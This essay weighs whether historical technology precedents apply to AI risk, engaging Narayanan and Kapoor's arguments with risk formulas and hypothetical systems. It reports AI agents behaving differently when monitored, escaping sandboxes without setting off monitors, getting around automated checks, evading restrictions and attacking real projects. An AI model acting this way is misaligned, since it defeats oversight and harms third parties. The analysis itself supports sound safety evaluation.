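This is an illustration, not a measurement of Mythos 5.2. A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide it isn't, or may decide it is and behave the same anyway. It might also suspect a test just as often in real use, which would give it the same reason to behave well there. Anthropic's published guidance for Claude encourages consistent behavior by asking it to act as if the consequences may be real. The danger comes from a system that can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each. A model may also suspect a test without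 writing the suspicion down.

Some evidence suggests that models change their behavior when they expect to be monitored. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote out much less of their reasoning when the company told them they were being monitored. Only the expected oversight had changed, so this meets the test for strategic adaptation, though writing out less reasoning falls far short of hiding a plan.

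Bad test results are easier to interpret than good ones, because a system that behaves well may only have recognised the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the AISI hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because misbehaviour in a test shows that the system is capable of it.

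### Staged trust and defences downstream

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative mainly because organisations extend trust in stages. A system has to work reliably on less important decisions long before anyone lets it make important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it before it could turn the world into paperclips.

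This argument holds for a system that misunderstands what people want, because it will misunderstand small jobs as well as large ones. Even then, the early tests have to resemble the later work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the example of a program from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was little help to a doctor still deciding whether to prescribe them. The fault wasn't deliberately concealed, and the hospitals' experience exposed it.

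The incidents of 2026 partly support the argument too. OpenAI's agents and Claude Mythos 5 both misbehaved in tests, before anyone had trusted them with more. But the argument also requires that early failures do little harm and that people notice them. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, yet a model that OpenAI was still using for research did most of the damage at Hugging Face. In the AISI exercise, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, and has since concluded that a test environment must prevent harm even when the model behaves unexpectedly.

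People were also slow to notice, and they can't learn from an accident until they know about it. One of the four incidents that Anthropic examined happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the incident, although the model did nothing to conceal it.

Strategic adaptation defeats staged trust much more thoroughly. An accountant who plans to rob her employer will keep perfect accounts until she can reach a sum worth stealing. Brown and Cox make the same point about attackers who wait until their chance of success is high enough. The most patient attackers strike least often and have the highest success rate, so a quiet period is weak evidence that nobody is waiting.

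Staged trust is very good at screening out careless systems, but it doesn't screen out systems that behave well only until they get a bigger job. Suppose that before any testing there is a 90% chance that a system is sound, a 9% chance that it is careless and fails one small job in a hundred, and a 1% chance that it is waiting for a bigger job before it misbehaves. After 500 small jobs without a failure, the chance that it is careless falls below 0.1%, because a careless system would almost certainly have failed at least once. The chance that it is waiting rises slightly, to 1.1%.

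Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is "a mere engineering problem". Unlike a bank with a dishonest accountant, they argue, developers can examine the inside of the system and use other AI systems to help detect deception. These advantages are real, but current trends are eroding some of them. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is less informative if the model can solve harder problems without writing.

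AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes occurred in perhaps 16% of all its runs. AISI had asked for the escapes and had tested a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Deception may well be an engineering problem, but calling it a "mere" engineering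 problem is hard to justify while it is getting harder to solve.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the main defences should lie downstream of the model, where an attack would do its damage. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether the email will be used for marketing or for phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords). Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. They expect the same defences to work against misaligned AI.

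This is the stronger of the two arguments, because it doesn't require the model to be honest or anyone to understand it. A bank that needs two people to approve a large payment has some protection against a dishonest clerk, a hacker or an AI agent. An AI that adapts its strategy weakens such defences but doesn't make them useless, since banks built them to stop people who adapt too. They fail when the AI system can influence them, as it can when a company lets one system write its software, review the code and watch the network.

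Emergency stops have the same weakness and several others. A trading halt works on programs that don't act in anticipation of it, and stopping a worm requires knowing which machines it has infected. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people's ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do.

Resilience depends least on knowing what will go wrong. Brown and Cox wanted the American government to spend less effort guessing where terrorists would strike and more on making power grids and other systems able to keep working or recover. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience for AI, although they start from a very different view of the danger. A hospital with its own generator can cope with a power cut whether the cause is a storm, a saboteur or a failed software update. But an opponent may attack the means of recovery.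 Criminals who encrypt companies' files for ransom often seek out and destroy the backups first, so companies keep offline copies. Resilience also doesn't help against outcomes from which nobody recovers, which are the outcomes people most fear from advanced AI.

### What security engineers learned from human opponents

People who design locks, codes and computer security have always had to plan for people who will try to defeat them. American safes, for instance, carry ratings such as TL-15, which means that expert testers with ordinary tools failed to open the door in 15 minutes. The rating is a time rather than a failure rate, and the owner can use it to work out how quickly guards must respond to an alarm.

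Designers can overestimate a code's security if they calculate as though the opponent will try settings at random. In the Second World War, the German army's Enigma machine had about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible settings, far too many for anyone to try. But the machine never turned a letter into itself. British codebreakers guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, such as the opening of a weather report, and ruled out every position where one of its letters matched the coded text. This helped them narrow down the settings enough for machines to test the rest. Every Enigma had this flaw, so it is much more like the 5% in the earlier calculation than the one in a million. The German navy investigated more than once whether the enemy was reading its messages, and decided that Enigma was safe.

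The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy captures the machinery. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out similar rules for computers. A program should have only the permissions its job requires, the computer should check every request, and users should share as few mechanisms as possible, because anything they share is a possible path between them. OpenAI broke the last rule in July 2026 when it gave thousands of agents the same software store and password.

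These rules suit AI agents well, because none of them depends on knowing what the opponent wants or whether it wants anything. They are also lessons from the history of technology, and they never assumed that the thing on the other side was an instrument. Premise 3 therefore needs rewriting:

3. A lesson from past technologies fails for an AI system when the lesson depends on the system being unable to do something that it can in fact do, such as copy itself or adapt to a test.

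The rules may carry over better than their numbers. A TL-15 safe holds for 15 minutes against burglars about as skilled as its testers. Burglars also need sleep, fear prison and can rob only one bank at a time, whereas about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A company that pays people to attack the safeguards around its AI system learns how long those safeguards hold against people. To learn how long they would hold against the system, it needs attackers at least as capable as the system. The best candidates may be copies of it, but if the system is hiding its abilities, the copies may hold back too.

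## Weighing the historical record in a particular case

How useful the history of earlier technologies is for judging an AI system depends on what that system can do. Three hypothetical systems illustrate how to assess this. The steps for each are to score it on the four properties, find its closest precedent, list the lessons that carry over, and identify the questions that can't be answered from the historical record.

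One system answers chemists' questions and takes no action. Another balances supply and demand on an electricity grid within limits that engineers have fixed. The last is a coding agent with an open-ended task, such as improving a company's software, plus internet access and the means to start copies of itself. Suppose that testing has produced these scores:

| Property | Chemistry assistant | Grid controller | Coding agent |
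|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | None | Full, within its limits | Full |
| Goal-directedness | Blank, since nobody has tested whether it steers its users | Partial | Full |
| Replication | None | None | Full if its copies can start further copies |
| Strategic adaptation | Blank | None | Blank |

### The chemistry assistant

The closest precedent is chemical knowledge, which people have used for both medicines and weapons. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Producing sarin was harder for the cult than finding the recipe. Although it had trained chemists and its own factory, it never made the tonnes it had planned, and the sarin it released was impure.

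Controlling materials and equipment is the lesson that carries over best. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument about biological weapons in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want defences placed where people buy supplies and sellers screen orders. Liability carries over too, because a chemist decides what to do with each of the AI's answers.

The gap concerns people rather than the system's goals. Aum's chemists had no tireless expert to tell them why a batch had failed, so their difficulties don't show how a similar group would do with one. A regulator would learn more from a trial in which novices attempted harmless but difficult reactions, half of them with the assistant's help, than from any further study of Aum. The blank cells matter less here, though a chemist who relies on the assistant for safety advice would want them filled.

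### The grid controller

For decades, grid operators have used computers that automatically adjust the output of power stations every few seconds to keep the grid's frequency steady. The failures resemble Knight Capital's. On 14 August 2003, alarm software in an Ohio control room stopped working, so the operators didn't know that they were losing power lines. About two hours later, some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. Congress then made reliability standards mandatory, and engineers could fix the faults without worrying that the grid would work around the repairs.

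Most of the engineering lessons carry over to this controller, including those about trusting test results and emergency stops. They depend on the controller being unable to override its limits. In August 2019, two large British generators disconnected after a lightning strike, and automatic relays cut off about a million customers to save the rest of the system. Relays like these respond to the grid's frequency and operate independently of the software that balances the grid. If the engineers had instead written the limits into the controller's own program, one bug could disable both the controller and its limits.

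The record can't show how several learning controllers would behave together. If the operators of neighbouring grids all bought the same model, their controllers might make the same mistake at the same moment. Simulations could reduce this uncertainty, and the operators could introduce the controllers one region at a time.

### The coding agent

No single older technology resembles the coding agent. Worms are the best precedent for copying, burglars for adaptation, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face for persistence at a task. Until somebody tests strategic adaptation, its blank entry should count as "full", because OpenAI's agents scored full marks against automated checks.

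Fewer of the lessons from earlier technologies hold here. A long clean record is weak evidence of safety, and a shutdown that relies on a list of the running copies may miss some. Narrow permissions, separate passwords and resilience still help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company replaced the affected credentials, tightened the rules on what could run on its clusters and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. The company had called in the FBI before it knew "who, or what" was attacking, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). None of these measures depended on knowing whether the attacker was a person or an AI.

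The gap is much wider here than in the other two cases. The Toronto worm copied itself but faced no defenders. OpenAI's agents got around automated checks but didn't copy themselves. There is no precedent for an agent that does both while people are trying to remove it.

### Adding the chance that history doesn't apply

A decision-maker can include such a gap in the calculation. Let w be the probability that the assumptions behind a precedent hold for the new system, r₁ the risk that the precedent suggests, and r₂ the risk if the assumptions fail. The total risk is

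$$R=w\,r_1+(1-w)\,r_2.$$

Suppose w is 80%, r₁ is 0.1% and r₂ is 10%. The total is 0.08% + 2% = 2.08%, and 96% of it comes from the second term, about which the record is silent. These figures are not estimates of the risk from any AI system. They only show how the formula behaves when somebody changes one input at a time:

| Change | Total risk | Share from the second term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.08% | 96% |
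| r₁ falls to zero | 2.00% | 100% |
| r₁ rises to 1% | 2.80% | 71% |
| w rises to 90% | 1.09% | 92% |
| w rises to 99% | 0.20% | 50% |
| r₂ falls to 1% | 0.28% | 71% |
| r₂ rises to 50% | 10.08% | 99% |

Even if r₁ were zero, the total would fall by only 0.08 percentage points, so more historical research to refine r₁ would hardly change it. Raising w, the confidence in the assumptions, by ten percentage points would nearly halve the total. The historical record would account for most of the total only if w were above about 99%.

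The result is different for the chemistry assistant. If its precedent fails, it will probably be because the assistant helps poisoners more than expected, and controls on materials would still work. With r₂ at 0.3% and w at 95%, the total is 0.11%, and 86% of that comes from the precedent.

The formula comes from *Probing the Improbable* (2008), in which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg applied it to safety reports. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the real figure is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's. They tested the idea on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. *Judicial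 Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) likewise concludes that the upper limit on the collider's risk mostly reflects the chance of a flawed safety assessment.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already tiny, a flaw in the argument behind it is more likely to mean that the risk is higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. They add that a second, independent argument shrinks the unknown part of the risk. Suppose the coding agent's owner has two separate reasons to trust the precedent: the agent's permissions keep it off other companies' systems, and tests found no strategic adaptation. If each reason has a 20% chance of being wrong and either alone would be enough, there is a 4% chance that both are wrong, and the total risk drops from 2.08% to about 0.5%. But if the agent can edit the logs that both reasons rely on, both could fail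 together, so they count as only one reason.

### Hopeful lessons

Technology has also reduced catastrophic risk, and people often expect AI to do the same. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar strength, killed about 3,400 in 2007, largely because the country had by then paid for shelters and a warning network. Vaccination had eradicated smallpox by 1980.

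The lesson from medicine depends least on an AI system following instructions. A vaccine designed by AI still has to pass a trial, which measures its effect on patients regardless of what the AI was aiming at. This holds as long as people run the trial and collect the results. Wealth protects people only if they own it and can spend it on shelters, so that lesson fails if AI systems control the resources. The lesson from forecasting depends on AI systems answering honestly. People can check a storm forecast within days, but they may have to rely on an AI system's forecast of its successor's behaviour before they can check it.

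The formula also applies to benefits. Suppose AI-designed medicines would cut the risk of a terrible pandemic by half a percentage point if the AI systems did as they were told, but the systems would raise it by one point if they didn't. With w at 80%, the expected reduction is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points. AI is still worth having in this example, but the expected benefit is only 40% of what the historical record alone would suggest. Applying the second term only to alarming precedents, or only to encouraging ones, prejudges the answer.

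### Whether such numbers have any basis

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the probability estimates used as inputs. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with records of similar events, a model of how the event happens, or personal judgement. Insurers have records of similar drivers, but human extinction through AI has no similar past events. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids with a physical model, but nobody has such a model of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median for experienced forecasters was 0.38%.

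Track records can't settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, an observer would need roughly a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which was better. They add that no model can give the probability that the model itself is wrong, which here is 1 − w.

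This objection is serious because it is strongest against w and r₂, the two inputs that matter most. Nobody should treat 2.08% as a finding. But leaving out the second term amounts to setting w at 100%, which has even less support. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal makes a similar point about past deaths from AI. Counting them would probably suggest a very low risk of extinction, but only from present technology.

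*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers another reply. The engineers who warned NASA against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large trials to cite either. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities. The comparison is fair up to a point, but AI forecasters have much less information than the engineers, who had seen damaged seals from earlier flights and knew which part worried them.

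Some sceptics go further than Narayanan and Kapoor. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi called it baseless to claim that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030, because nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build a smarter machine. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) replies that her argument would seem to rule out forecasting any invention before somebody had made it. He is right, but Narayanan and Kapoor's position doesn't depend on her argument. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and object only to basing public policy on unsupported probabilities.

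Their reason is partly political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't one. They accept that forecasts may help companies, so their objection applies less to a firm deciding what its own coding agent may do. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out a weakness in their position. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they could know that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable.

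### Deciding without a probability

A decision-maker can work backwards from the choice to the highest risk worth accepting. Suppose internet access makes the coding agent worth an extra $1 million a year, and the worst accident would cost $1 billion. Access is worth having only if it adds less than a 0.1% yearly chance of that accident. If the precedent accounts for 0.05%, the risk it doesn't cover has to stay below roughly one in 2,000. The company doesn't need an exact estimate of that risk, only a judgment about whether anyone could defend a figure that low for a system nobody has tested for strategic adaptation. This approach fails when the loss is extinction, which has no sensible price. If the loss is treated as infinite, even a minute probability of it rules out every option, including some of the precautions.

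Another option is to report ignorance separately. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six faces is certain to have a star, which gives what he calls a Belief of 1/6, and as many as four could have one, which gives a Plausibility of 4/6. The gap between the two is ignorance. He suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that a disaster will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

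The answers can matter more than the probability. An expert who says 25% may have solid evidence on both sides, or may have almost no evidence and be 99.6% ignorant. More tests would help greatly in the second case but very little in the first. Lohn concedes, though, that this is still an attempt to quantify the unknowable, and that different ways of combining experts' judgements give different results. For example, if two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and the rest of their judgement is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that nothing will happen, it is only 3% or 4%, depending on the method.

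Tests can also change w itself. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor see catastrophic misalignment as the same kind of risk, one that may turn out to be zero and that research can clarify. Researchers can test, for example, whether an agent can copy itself past a firewall or behaves differently when it expects a test. The table above suggests that money spent on such tests does more good than money spent on a more thorough history of computer worms.

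Some measures are worth taking at almost any level of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of accidents. A company can also agree in advance what it will do when things go wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* sets out warning levels for loss of control, from 0 for normal operation to 5 for a fundamental compromise of the means of control. The owner of the coding agent might decide to cut its network access the same day if unexplained copies appear, without first debating how likely a disaster is. The institute's 2025 exercises suggest that such plans need practice, because monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

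### Mistakes in using precedents

People often treat agency as all or nothing. Someone who hears that the grid controller "makes its own decisions" may fear it as much as the coding agent, although the controller can't copy itself and doesn't respond to its overseers. Someone else may call the coding agent a mere tool because a person gave it the task. A score can also go out of date. In 2023 chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it plan and run reactions. A chemistry assistant connected this way no longer scores "none" for autonomy, and its owner has to work through the case again.

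Another mistake is to choose a conclusion first and then look for a precedent that supports it. The Foundation for American Innovation called the Hugging Face attack a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for the failures to expect in complex, tightly connected systems such as nuclear plants. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. Calling it a normal accident implies that the system should be simplified, while calling it a warning shot implies that something worse is coming and that the agents need to change. Both descriptions fit some of the facts, so applying either label isn't enough to show which response is right.

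Nuclear technology presents a similar choice. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI accidents should be compared to nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build weapons but not power stations, because the harm from an unsafe power station falls mainly on the country that built it. Their precedent therefore depends on the harm staying local. But Chernobyl's fallout reached much of Europe, and the harm from OpenAI's test fell on Hugging Face. Writing down the scores and the necessary conditions before choosing a precedent makes it harder to overlook cases like these.

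The Hugging Face incident is also the most likely to mislead people who generalise from one event. The test ran without the usual safeguards, and Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that had used the message board, a small share of those that OpenAI launched. Their figures show what those agents did, but not how an average agent would behave, let alone one from another company.

Dismissing the attack as a one-off would be just as wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots a range of incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it did to hide this. But these incidents don't show how often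 such behavior occurs. The public AI Incident Database relies on news reports, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, so it leaves out incidents that journalists didn't notice or find interesting.

Investigators can still learn a good deal from a single incident if they can repeat it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The most informative step would be to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. If it did, other developers could check whether their own models had learned from the same kind of data.
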